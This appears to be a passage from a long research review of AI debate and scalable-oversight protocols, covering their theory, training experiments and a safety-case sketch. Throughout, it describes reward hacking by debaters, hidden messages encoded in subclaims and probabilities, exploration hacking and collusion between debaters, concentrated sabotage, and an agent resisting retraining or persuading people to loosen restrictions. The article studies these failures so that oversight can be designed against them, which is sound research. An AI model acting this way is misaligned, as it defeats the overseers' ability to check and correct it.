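If the output is false, more than a fraction *e* of the listed answers are wrong. The chance that the sample includes none of the wrong answers is at most (1 − *e*)^(2/*e*), which is below 14%. When *e* is 10%, the judge checks 20 answers, however long the list is.

This is the same idea as Bob's random draw, except that every entry has equal weight. In the tree of four-to-one votes, equal weights took 116 questions to reach 95% confidence, while FBS debate took 47. A larger difference is that Alice must carry out the entire computation, and the verifier must know its exact steps in advance. In FBS debate, she can invent her argument as she goes, and she writes only 20 subclaims per run. That makes FBS debate a better fit for open-ended work such as software or research, where nobody can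 specify the right series of questions beforehand. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem how to verify tasks that the overseer does not know how to perform.

They also have a protocol that needs no robustness and only one query to the judge. It assumes that the judge's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula with only low powers of its inputs. Alice commits to one polynomial that encodes her questions and another that encodes the answers, and the verifier tests them against the judge at a random point. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so the test would almost certainly catch even one false answer among millions.

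This protocol avoids the rho^*d* limit because the judge is no longer an arbitrary black box. But the random point usually lies between the real questions. One can extend a database mathematically to have values at such points, but a question halfway between two others means nothing to a human judge.

Without robustness or some structure in the judge, a single prover cannot save many queries in general. Chen and colleagues cite *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* for this. In that paper, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) study a black box that gives an independent random answer to each question. They prove that for some computations of *t* steps, the verifier's number of queries must grow in proportion to *t*, even if the verifier can question the prover at length and even if a cheating prover has limited computing power. Human judgement is not random, so the theorem does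 not rule out methods that exploit its regularities.

### Rewinding the prover

A developer who runs an AI on its own machines can save the model's state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different one. The restored model has no memory of the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit its first. The OpenAI researchers used the same idea in their debates between people by letting a debater cross-examine a saved copy of the opponent.

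*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this to replace the cryptographic fingerprint. The prover works out its list of answers, and the verifier then saves the prover's state. Before each request for part of the list, the verifier restores that state, so the prover's replies all come from one fixed list, as if it had committed to the list in advance. The guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, and an honest prover's work grows only in proportion to the size of the original computation. The guarantee fails if the prover can store information outside the saved state, for instance in a file that the verifier does not restore.

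To test the protocol, Guan and colleagues rebuilt the judge from the 2018 handwritten-digit experiment, a network that receives only six pixels of an image. They ran it on many random six-pixel views of the same image and took a majority vote. As the number of views rose from 256 to about 67 million, the verifier's median number of queries stayed between 74 and 80, and its chance of accepting a false result was less than one in a trillion. For the largest numbers of views, the prover took about 60 times as long as computing the vote directly.

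The test shows that the method runs at scale, but the task was easy because the researchers chose 50 images for which the vote was already robust. They also point out that, for a simple majority, the verifier could have sampled about as many views itself, without a prover. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to decide what to ask next.

Rewinding does not remove the limit on checking. The protocol still requires a robust computation, and the number of queries to the judge still grows in proportion to 1/*e*. The lower bound for debate also holds with rewinding. A saved state lets the verifier hold Alice to what she has said, but she says exactly the same thing in worlds A, B and C. Only the judge's answers about the studies differ, so the verifier can tell the worlds apart only by asking the judge.

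## Training language models on the protocol

The theorems describe each debater's best strategies, but a developer has to get a language model to find those strategies through many small updates based on noisy rewards. Brown-Cohen and Irving called this the biggest question for experiments, and thought the protocol as written might be too restrictive for a working training method. They wanted experimenters to keep its division of roles, consistency rewards and final verdict by the judge, but not necessarily every detail of the rules.

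### Advice for experimenters

In most experiments on debate, both sides have the same role and differ only in who speaks first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead recommend the unequal roles of their own protocol, which suit open-ended tasks better.

They also recommend estimating uncertainty explicitly, because the rewards depend on Bob's probabilities. A developer can ask the model the same question many times and count the answers, or read the probability that the model assigns to "true" as its next word (a token probability). For example, both debaters could answer whether the claim seems true at each step of Alice's argument, and the developer could compare their token probabilities.

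When Bob estimates a probability by counting sampled answers, Alice can profit from the sampling error. Suppose that, as far as anyone can tell, a function has a 0.8 chance of being correct, and Bob's model says "correct" 80% of the time. With 20 samples, his estimate will typically be off by about 0.09. Alice sees the estimate before she makes her call, so if she knows that 0.8 is right, she can call "too high" on a 0.9 and "too low" on a 0.7. At the judge's stake of 1, this earns her about 0.07 per debate, more than twice the honest reward of 1/32 in the four-level example. Bob needs over 100 samples to bring her gain below 1/32.

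Token probabilities don't have this noise, though they may be badly calibrated. They can also supply the joint distribution that the rules require. If Bob's model answers all five subclaims in one reply, the probability of each answer depends on the answers before it, and the product of the five probabilities is the probability of the whole combination.

The third recommendation is to update Bob several times for each update to Alice. With unequal roles, this means Bob learns to spot the flaws in Alice's current solutions before she learns from debating him.

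### Guan and Hou's experiment

Guan and Hou trained language models on a version of the protocol and published the results in June 2026. Theirs appears to be the only published attempt so far. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular option was the right answer.

The prover and the estimator were separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model with a billion parameters. Guan and Hou also tried a 3-billion-parameter version and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Two commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human judge. They judged each claim at the bottom of the tree by majority vote over several checks.

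Training ran for up to 100 iterations with the smallest model:

1. The two models held three debates on each claim in a batch.
2. The estimator learned from the transcripts to reduce its Brier score, which is the squared difference between its probability for a subclaim and the oracle's label of 1 or 0.
3. In every fifth iteration, the prover learned too, through GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely. A penalty discouraged it from drifting far from the original model.

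Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6, and its Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving. For comparison, an estimator that always answers 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, and one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time has a score of 0.24. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. The larger models did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 iterations.

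Guan and Hou include a debate from the 3-billion-parameter model that shows what went wrong. The prover's first subclaim does not represent the claim above it, and the claim at the bottom has no direct connection to the first subclaim. The estimator gives estimates close to 0.5 at every level, even though its prompt includes the passage.

### Was the failure structural?

Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, not caused by small models or an imperfect implementation. In their view, a game can reward honesty at equilibrium even if gradient-based training has no way to reach that equilibrium. But they write that their results do not refute the protocol, and they list model scale as their first limitation.

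The estimator's failure is the best reason to doubt Guan and Hou's conclusion. They trained the estimator with ordinary supervised learning on labelled examples, which should be easier than learning in the protocol, where Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's and nobody labels the subclaims. If a model can't learn to estimate probabilities even from labels, the problem lies in the model, the labels or the amount of training rather than in the game's incentives, which played no part in that training.

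The prover's results are just as hard to attribute to incentives. The prover is updated once every five iterations, so it receives at most 20 updates in 100 iterations, and 24 in the longest run of the largest model. Guan and Hou's abstract describes agents that converge to degenerate strategies, some of which exploit the estimator's weaknesses. But a prover that has barely changed has not converged, so its behaviour doesn't show where the rewards would eventually lead.

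Other parts of the protocol were missing. Guan and Hou describe no aggregation rule. Without one, a program cannot check Bob's new estimates against his old ones, and Alice's reward in the middle rounds depends on that check. To reflect the stability requirement, they took majority votes among the oracle's repeated checks. Those votes make the oracle less noisy, but stability depends on how a claim's verdict changes with its subclaims, and no verdict on the claim can be drawn from subclaims that are no longer relevant to it.

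The trees were shallow and none of the debates contained a deliberately hidden flaw, so the experiment could not test whether the protocol resists obfuscation, as Guan and Hou acknowledge. They also describe two baselines, a model that answers directly and a conventional debate in which the opponent picks the subclaim, but give results for neither. Without those results, readers cannot tell whether the protocol was at fault, because the same small models might have failed under any rules.

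The experiment shows that models of this size do not produce sensible trees of subclaims when training does not reward them for it. The completeness theorem assumes a prover who can answer every subclaim correctly, which these provers were far from able to do. An experiment would be evidence of a structural failure only if the prover split claims competently, the estimator was well calibrated, and the rewards still pulled both models away from honesty over a long training run.

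### Larger runs with simpler rules

Google DeepMind has trained much larger models on a simpler debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which Brown-Cohen co-wrote, studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a language model scores the answers. One copy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and another copy critiqued the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether the answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the share against.

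The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure progress and to train one comparison model:

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. When the judge worked alone, the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising, because it was learning to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps. This advantage matters more than the narrower gap, because on tasks without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training.

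In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with a limit of up to 150 words, which also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. In prover-estimator debate, Bob could not exploit the judge's preference for length because he supplies only numbers, though Alice still writes everything the judge reads.

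These results make it hard to believe that adversarial games generally fail under gradient-based training. But the debate had no subclaims, probabilities or recursion, and the judge read the entire solution. The experiment tested the advice about unequal roles but not the advice about giving Bob extra updates, because both roles shared one model and learned at the same time.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, asked whether the critic needs training at all. Its researchers imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques for 28 questions about code, visual puzzles and formal proofs, then selecting those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate. Selecting the strongest critiques had no clear further effect, although the method was too noisy to detect a small one.

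If that result carried over to prover-estimator debate, a developer could save most of the cost of training Bob. One reason to doubt that it would is that a critic can help by pointing out an obvious mistake, whereas Bob's estimates have to withstand an Alice who is learning to exploit them. Arcadia Alignment names protocols that split problems into subclaims as a next step. However, its method needs about 52,500 model calls per question for three turns, costing around $500, and the number of calls grows exponentially with the depth of the debate.

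### Critics of critics in mathematics

Li and colleagues also regard another kind of training as debate-like. In it, one model criticises a proof and a second model criticises the criticism. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used this training for a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language.

Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor gaps or 0 for fatal errors. A verifier model then learned to list the problems in a proof and predict its score, and lost reward in proportion to how far its prediction was from the mathematicians' score. The verifier could still get full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the problems. To prevent this, the researchers trained a "meta-verifier" on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports to check whether the listed problems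 exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier supplied those ratings, part of the rise could come from the verifier learning to write reports that it rates highly but that are no more accurate.

The proof writer learned from the verifier's scores and also had to grade its own work. The proof counted for 76% of its reward and the self-assessment for 24%. If the proof was hopeless, the writer could earn up to 0.24 by admitting the errors and nothing by claiming the proof was complete. Prover-estimator debate has no comparable reward for Alice if she admits she cannot support her answer.

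In each round of training, the researchers improved the verifier before the proof writer, much as Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise for Bob and Alice. The resulting system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so critics that learn alongside the model they criticise can work at a large scale. The researchers trained the verifier to match correct labels, though, and did not reward it for defeating the proof writer.

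In the last two rounds, models produced those labels without human experts. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every problem it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed no problems, the proof counted as correct. Shao and colleagues found that the automatic labels agreed well with experts, but the proofs were short enough for the models to examine in full. A larger, obfuscated argument would have received a perfect score if no model could find its flaw.

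### What theorists have proved about learning

A proof that the equilibrium is honest does not show that debaters can learn to play it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study this learning problem for a general form of debate in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. Questions arrive one at a time. A proposer answers, a responder argues back, and the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict. The debaters know a set of ways the judge might react to arguments, but not which one describes the actual judge, and they never see the correct answers. The paper measures success by how many questions the proposer gets wrong.

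Their simplest example repeats a single question and gives the proposer two arguments to choose from. The judge always reaches the true answer if the proposer uses the sound argument, but accepts whatever answer the responder gives if the proposer uses the weak one. The proposer starts with a random answer and a random argument, keeps them as long as it wins, and tries another pair when it loses. One time in four, it starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the responder then agrees with it every round, the proposer always wins and so never changes its wrong answer.

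A responder that minimises its worst-case losses has no reason to disagree with the proposer. In the worst case, the proposer has the right answer and the sound argument, so every reply loses and all replies are equally good by this standard. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the losses the responder could have avoided, which they call its regret. A responder with no regret always contradicts the proposer, and the proposer then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however many rounds they play. Ordinary training would probably also lead the responder to contradict the proposer, since it rewards the responder for the debates it actually wins and contradiction wins some of them.

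In another of their examples, competing debaters that minimise worst-case regret can get half of all questions wrong, while debaters that cooperate make at most one mistake. On most of the questions, the proposer cannot know which argument the judge will accept, so it may lose half the time even with the right answer. A proposer that also keeps guessing on the one remaining question, whose answer it could have learned, still minimises worst-case regret. But a proposer that remembers the answer does too, so the theorem shows only that competition can fail to teach the truth.

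Lechner and colleagues conclude that cooperative training deserves more attention, but it is unclear how a developer would train debaters to cooperate. The cooperating debaters share the goal of making few mistakes, but nobody in this setting observes the mistakes, so developers cannot directly reward the debaters for avoiding them. In the original form of debate, the two sides competed because developers could not assume that a model's goal was to give correct answers.

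They also measure how many mistakes a fallible judge causes. For each set of possible judges they define a number *d*, the fewest mistakes that cooperating debaters with a fixed strategy can guarantee when every verdict is right. If *k* verdicts are wrong, for some sets of judges every learner makes on the order of *k* × *d* mistakes. With *d* = 10, a hundred wrong verdicts could lead to about a thousand wrong answers. In ordinary online learning, where the learner normally sees the correct labels, *k* wrong labels cause only about *k* mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly.

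These theorems assume a yes-or-no verdict and a judge whose reactions the debaters have to discover. They do not apply directly to prover-estimator debate, where rewards vary in size and most come from comparing Bob's estimates with each other. No one has proved that gradient-based training leads Alice and Bob to their honest equilibrium.

### Designing a better test

Barnes and Irving want experiments with people in which debate has to be right almost every time. These experiments can be small, because 59 correct verdicts in a row are enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, a true accuracy below 95%. By contrast, reliably showing that debate raises accuracy from 50% to 55% takes around 1,600 judgements with debate and as many without. The 59 verdicts would mean little, though, unless the dishonest debaters were skilled at obfuscation.

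The most recent large study with human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), instead measured how much debate improved judges' accuracy. In five experiments, a total of 507 people judged claims about little-known science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued in three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single AI argue for one answer did not help. Initial accuracy was low partly by design, because about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. The result is encouraging for debate as an aid to judgement, but the judges were still wrong about two times in five, which is far short of Barnes's standard, and the debates were too short to hide a flaw in a large argument.

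An experiment with an AI judge needs a sufficiently capable judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beat a single adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Below that level, a poor result may be due more to the judge than to the protocol.

Training also lacks a supply of obfuscated arguments. None of the datasets that Irving hoped for in 2025 appears to be public yet. Guan and Hou would leave obfuscation until last. They plan to start with claims that a program can check exactly, then measure and filter the prover's subclaims, train the estimator separately until its calibration improves, and only then train the two models together, with many estimator updates for each prover update.

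An experimenter could meet several of these needs by using Alice's argument that RSA-2048 is prime, but replacing that number with a product of two known primes. A program could then check every subclaim. With a single level of five intervals, Alice should win about four in five debates under the older rules. Under the new rules, her average gain should fall to nearly zero as Bob learns to spread his doubt. Code with planted bugs would be a harder test, because some functions look riskier than others and Bob would have to learn every clue that Alice might use. The experimenter would also need true claims supported by wide majorities, to check that Bob's doubts do not defeat an honest Alice.

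FBS debate, the October 2026 protocol, can help separate the prover's difficulties from the estimator's. A short program can play Bob, so only Alice has to learn, and she does so against a fixed opponent. If a model can't learn to give honest, stable arguments under those rules, a better estimator is unlikely to help. If it can, but fails in prover-estimator debate with the same questions and judge, the cause is more likely to be the interaction between two learning players, which Guan and Hou identified as the problem.

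## What the guarantees assume about the judge and the debaters

Even if training succeeds and both debaters play honestly, the guarantees depend on the judge. The theorems define the judge's verdict on every leaf as correct. If the judge makes mistakes, Alice learns to give the answer that judge would reach by ruling on every leaf.

### A judge with a systematic bias

Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random errors to cancel out over training, and worry only about systematic ones. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner raised a hypothetical systematic error in which judges always find claims with a positive tone probable and claims with a negative tone improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she controls their tone.

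Suppose the judge accepts positively worded claims and rejects negatively worded ones, so it accepts "the function returns the right total" but rejects "the function never returns a wrong total", which means the same thing. Alice sees Bob's probability for a claim before she splits it. If he gives 0.5, she can call "too low" and word every subclaim positively. Bob might predict the judge's verdicts and give each subclaim a probability of 1, but his table then implies 1 for the original claim, and Alice collects half the stake. If he stays at 0.5, she can collect at the judge's verdict instead. If he had started with 0.9, she would have called "too high" and worded every subclaim negatively. With rho = 2, half the stake in the last split before the verdict is 1/4, which is eight times the honest reward in a four-level debate.

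Irving replied that debate is a way to speed up a much larger computation, in which someone expands every branch and asks the judge about every leaf. Safety then requires that the full computation give safe answers even when slightly perturbed, and that debate training reproduce one of those answers. If the judge is biased, the first requirement fails whether or not debate training works. Irving called this a big issue and mentioned organisations that plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, where people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

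But debate can also make a bias worse, because Alice picks the wording and the judge sees only one leaf. Anyone who expanded the whole tree would see the same claim in both wordings and could notice that the verdicts conflict.

Isolated mistakes by the judge do less harm than a bias. If every vote in a four-level tree splits four to one, the judge has to misjudge at least 16 leaves before a false conclusion looks true, though a single bias can cause all 16 errors. Bob can cast doubt on arguments more fragile than this.

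### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Irving proposed a partial remedy in UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, though nobody knows which. Bob may reject up to that fraction of questions and replace the judge's answers with any he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if her argument holds no matter which set of questions that size the judge gets wrong. To stop Bob from changing which questions he rejects during the debate, the verifier saves a copy of him at the start. It queries the copy to find out which questions to reject, and uses a random sample to check that the copy doesn't reject too many.

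A judge's error rate depends on which questions are counted. A judge might be wrong on only one in a thousand of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters could bring up only the kind it gets wrong. Developers can see which questions their debaters ask, but they still have to assume how accurate the judge is on them.

A reader of Irving's post pointed out that counting ordinary questions also makes Bob too strong. All the questions about one pull request are a tiny share of everything people ask, so Bob could mark every one of them and defeat any argument that relies on the judge. Commenters also ask how to measure the judge's error rate without known answers. One suggestion is to compare the judge with larger teams of experts who take more time. Another is to raise the assumed rate until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little, although this chooses the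 rate for competitiveness rather than safety.

The rule also has no proof for debaters with limited computing power. In their 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still list systematic judge error as a problem for future protocols.

### Questions that people are bad at judging

In the comments on UK AISI's post about the safety case, Wei Dai worried that training would push judges onto unfamiliar questions, which people answer confusedly or need long philosophical reflection to answer. Irving compared the situation to Newtonian physics, whose limits began to appear long before physicists had a replacement. Debaters might be unable to explain a better theory to the judge, but they could still argue that the judge's current theory is unreliable for a particular question. The system would then leave some questions unanswered. Dai doubted that people can define the limits of their philosophical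 theories, and thought that relying on flawed ones would be disastrous if an adversary was looking for the gaps.

Some questions may be hard to judge however far the debaters split them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues write in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that current protocols assume a single person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. In alignment research, a subtask might be to decide how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and experts may disagree about the answer. Splitting the work is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true.

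A judge can also judge every leaf claim correctly and still be misled. In the experiments with people, a dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean two different things. Buhl and colleagues warn that prover-estimator debate may not catch this, because it has no cross-examination and each claim can be true as the judge reads it. The theorems exclude this case by assuming that correct answers to the subclaims always produce the correct answer to the claim above them.

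### What Bob has to know

The soundness proof lets Bob consult Alice's strategy, so he can correct his estimate when her choice of subclaim reveals a bug that only she knows about. In practice, Bob can do this only if he has a copy of Alice or knows what she knows.

Gurkenglas, the reader who had asked what happens when only Alice knows where the flaw is, objected that Brown-Cohen and Irving never stated this assumption. Irving conceded that they may have failed to state it explicitly because they had worked with it for years. He explained that if the two debaters are similar, and Bob can attend to Alice's thoughts or her context, she shouldn't be able to hide things from him. If she is a stronger or very different model, she will be able to navigate some arguments in ways Bob can't defend against. He wrote that any result of this type needs some kind of "B knows what A knows" condition.

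A weaker Bob can even make lying more profitable than honesty. Suppose nine in ten of the programs in training work. Alice can recognise the broken ones, but Bob can't, so he gives every program a probability of 0.9. With one level and rho = 2, the opening stake is 1/4. On a broken program, Alice's opening rewards are:

| Alice's answer | Average opening reward |
|---|---|
| "It works" (false) | 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.225 |
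| "It doesn't work" (true) | 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025 |

Whichever answer Alice gives, she can still pick the broken function and call "too high", so her later gains are the same. The opening reward therefore gives her an incentive to repeat what Bob already believes.

Using the same model for Alice and Bob doesn't always preserve the guarantee. If Alice saw a test fail while writing the code, a fresh copy that reads only the finished code lacks that information. A developer also loses the guarantee by using a smaller model as Bob to save money, or by using an older, more trusted model to check a new one.

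### Correct answers that still do harm

Many tasks have more than one good solution. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) describes how an AI could use this freedom for a hidden purpose. If researchers ask it which experiment to run next, it might give sound advice every time but never mention a problem they have overlooked. It could also choose, from several equally good programs, one that contains a message for another copy of itself or an opening for a later attack.

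The rules of prover-estimator debate give Alice many ways to send such messages. If Bob's estimates are right, all three of her possible calls earn her zero reward on average, and it doesn't matter which subclaim she picks. In a debate with four levels and five subclaims per claim, she makes five calls and four picks, which can be combined in 3⁵ × 5⁴ = 151,875 ways. That is enough to encode about 17 bits, not counting anything hidden in her wording. If Bob learned her code, he could penalize it by shifting his estimates against the calls he expects, but he couldn't penalize messages in her wording this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name hidden information in subclaims as another problem for future protocols.

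Pfau and Irving propose a separate game to make Alice's choices less predictable:

1. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice produces an output. If Bob's test doesn't label it evil, she wins.
3. If the test does label it evil, Bob wins if he can produce a similarly good output that passes. Otherwise Alice wins.

Alice doesn't know the test, so with unlimited computing power her best strategy is to choose at random among all the good outputs. If every harmful output has a harmless alternative close to it, at least half of what she produces is harmless.

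A critic in the comments objected that half is far too low and saw no way to raise it to nearly all. Bob could also choose a test that labels harmless outputs evil, which would push a well-behaved Alice towards harm. Pfau and Irving's side replied that the main aim is to stop Alice from serving the same hidden goal across many tasks, and that most of Bob's tests would concern features irrelevant to safety. The critic preferred to penalise outputs that a careful human would be unlikely to produce, but this requires human examples and may limit the system to human ability. Neither side had experimental results for the game.

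Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) prove in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that the problem occurs in doubly-efficient debate. In the version for judges whose answers vary, Alice can slightly raise all the probabilities she reports to signal one hidden fact, or lower them to signal the opposite. With the published constants, she can shift each probability by up to about 1/2,400 with almost no effect on the outcome. A transcript of six million steps is then long enough, up to a constant factor, to reveal the fact. As a partial fix, they let the opponent challenge a run of reports that are all shifted in the same direction. This fix doesn't carry over directly to prover-estimator debate, where Bob supplies the probabilities and Alice is free to vary her words and choices instead.

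### "Usefulness, but not for safety"

Brown-Cohen and Irving write that stability is "required for usefulness, but not for safety". The soundness theorem supports this in one sense, since it limits a dishonest Alice's average reward even when her arguments are fragile.

In their safety case sketch, published a month before the protocol, Buhl and colleagues wrote that the protocol will return no answer when a question is unstable, so instability doesn't lead to false outputs. But the published rules require Alice to answer yes or no, and they include no step that withholds her answer if the argument for it is fragile.

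Suppose 50 of 99 studies of a drug's side effects find harm, and the question is whether most of them do. The true answer is yes, but Bob can reject it outright while doubting each of the 50 studies by only 2%. With one level and a rho of 2, a truthful Alice gets a reward of 0.02 instead of the usual 1/4. As long as Bob rejects the claim, she can get an extra 1/4 by falsely answering no. Once he adapts, the false answer gets her almost nothing, but the reward for the true answer is still so small that training favours it only weakly. Either way, a user who asks about the drug may get the wrong answer.

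The developer's only warning is a low average payoff, which doesn't show which questions lowered it. If a tenth of the questions are fragile and Alice earns nothing on them, the developer can infer from the payoff that at least 88% of her answers are correct, but the errors could all be about drug safety. Her reward on a single question doesn't show whether that answer is correct either, because the guarantee applies only to the average.

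Safety therefore requires stability unless developers refuse to deploy a system with a low average payoff, or something else filters out the fragile questions. FBS debate comes closer to the behaviour in the sketch. It usually gives no answer to a fragile question, because neither a fragile truth nor a lie is likely to win all 47 runs.

### The error rate a safety case needs

In the sketch, an AI agent does research for an AI company inside an offline data centre. It works for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends out a paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger is sabotage, such as faked data or a paper with false claims.

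The argument has four parts:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium.
2. At that equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit.
4. An agent with that error rate can't do unacceptable damage.

Prover-estimator debate is meant to supply the second part. For the fourth, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible and ask how many bad actions successful sabotage would take. They give no figures, but the theorem on Alice's accuracy allows a rough calculation. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run, and each is the subject of a debate with four levels and a rho of 2:

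| Guaranteed accuracy | Bad actions per run, on average | Stability and A-provability may each fail on at most |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 1 question in 3,200 |
| 99% | 100 | 1 question in 16,000 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 1 question in 160,000 |

If 20 bad actions were enough for sabotage, even 95% or 99% accuracy would be far too low. At 99.9%, the average number of bad actions per run is below 20, but the theorem limits only that average. Over 100 runs, it would allow 1,000 bad actions, and an agent waiting for the right moment could concentrate them in one run. The sketch relies on frequent retraining to keep the error rate from drifting, and on the resets to stop the agent from coordinating across runs.

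As an extra check on the finished paper, a version of the model trained for this purpose debates it *n* times, and the developers use the paper only if the judge finds it true every time. If each debate independently caught a false paper half the time, ten debates would miss only one false paper in 1,024. But a judge with a blind spot would make the same mistake in all ten.

The first part of the argument also has a gap, because the debaters might deliberately avoid strategies that would earn them more reward, to keep training from reinforcing those strategies. For instance, Bob could keep quiet about flaws in Alice's arguments if both shared a hidden goal. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. A critic in the comments on UK AISI's post argued that a complete solution would be nearly as hard as alignment itself. An AI might know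 a password that developers could check quickly but that training would never find by trial and error.

One of the sketch's authors, replying to another sceptic there, agreed that the fourth part is the weakest, because the agent might persuade people to relax the restrictions or interfere with its own retraining.
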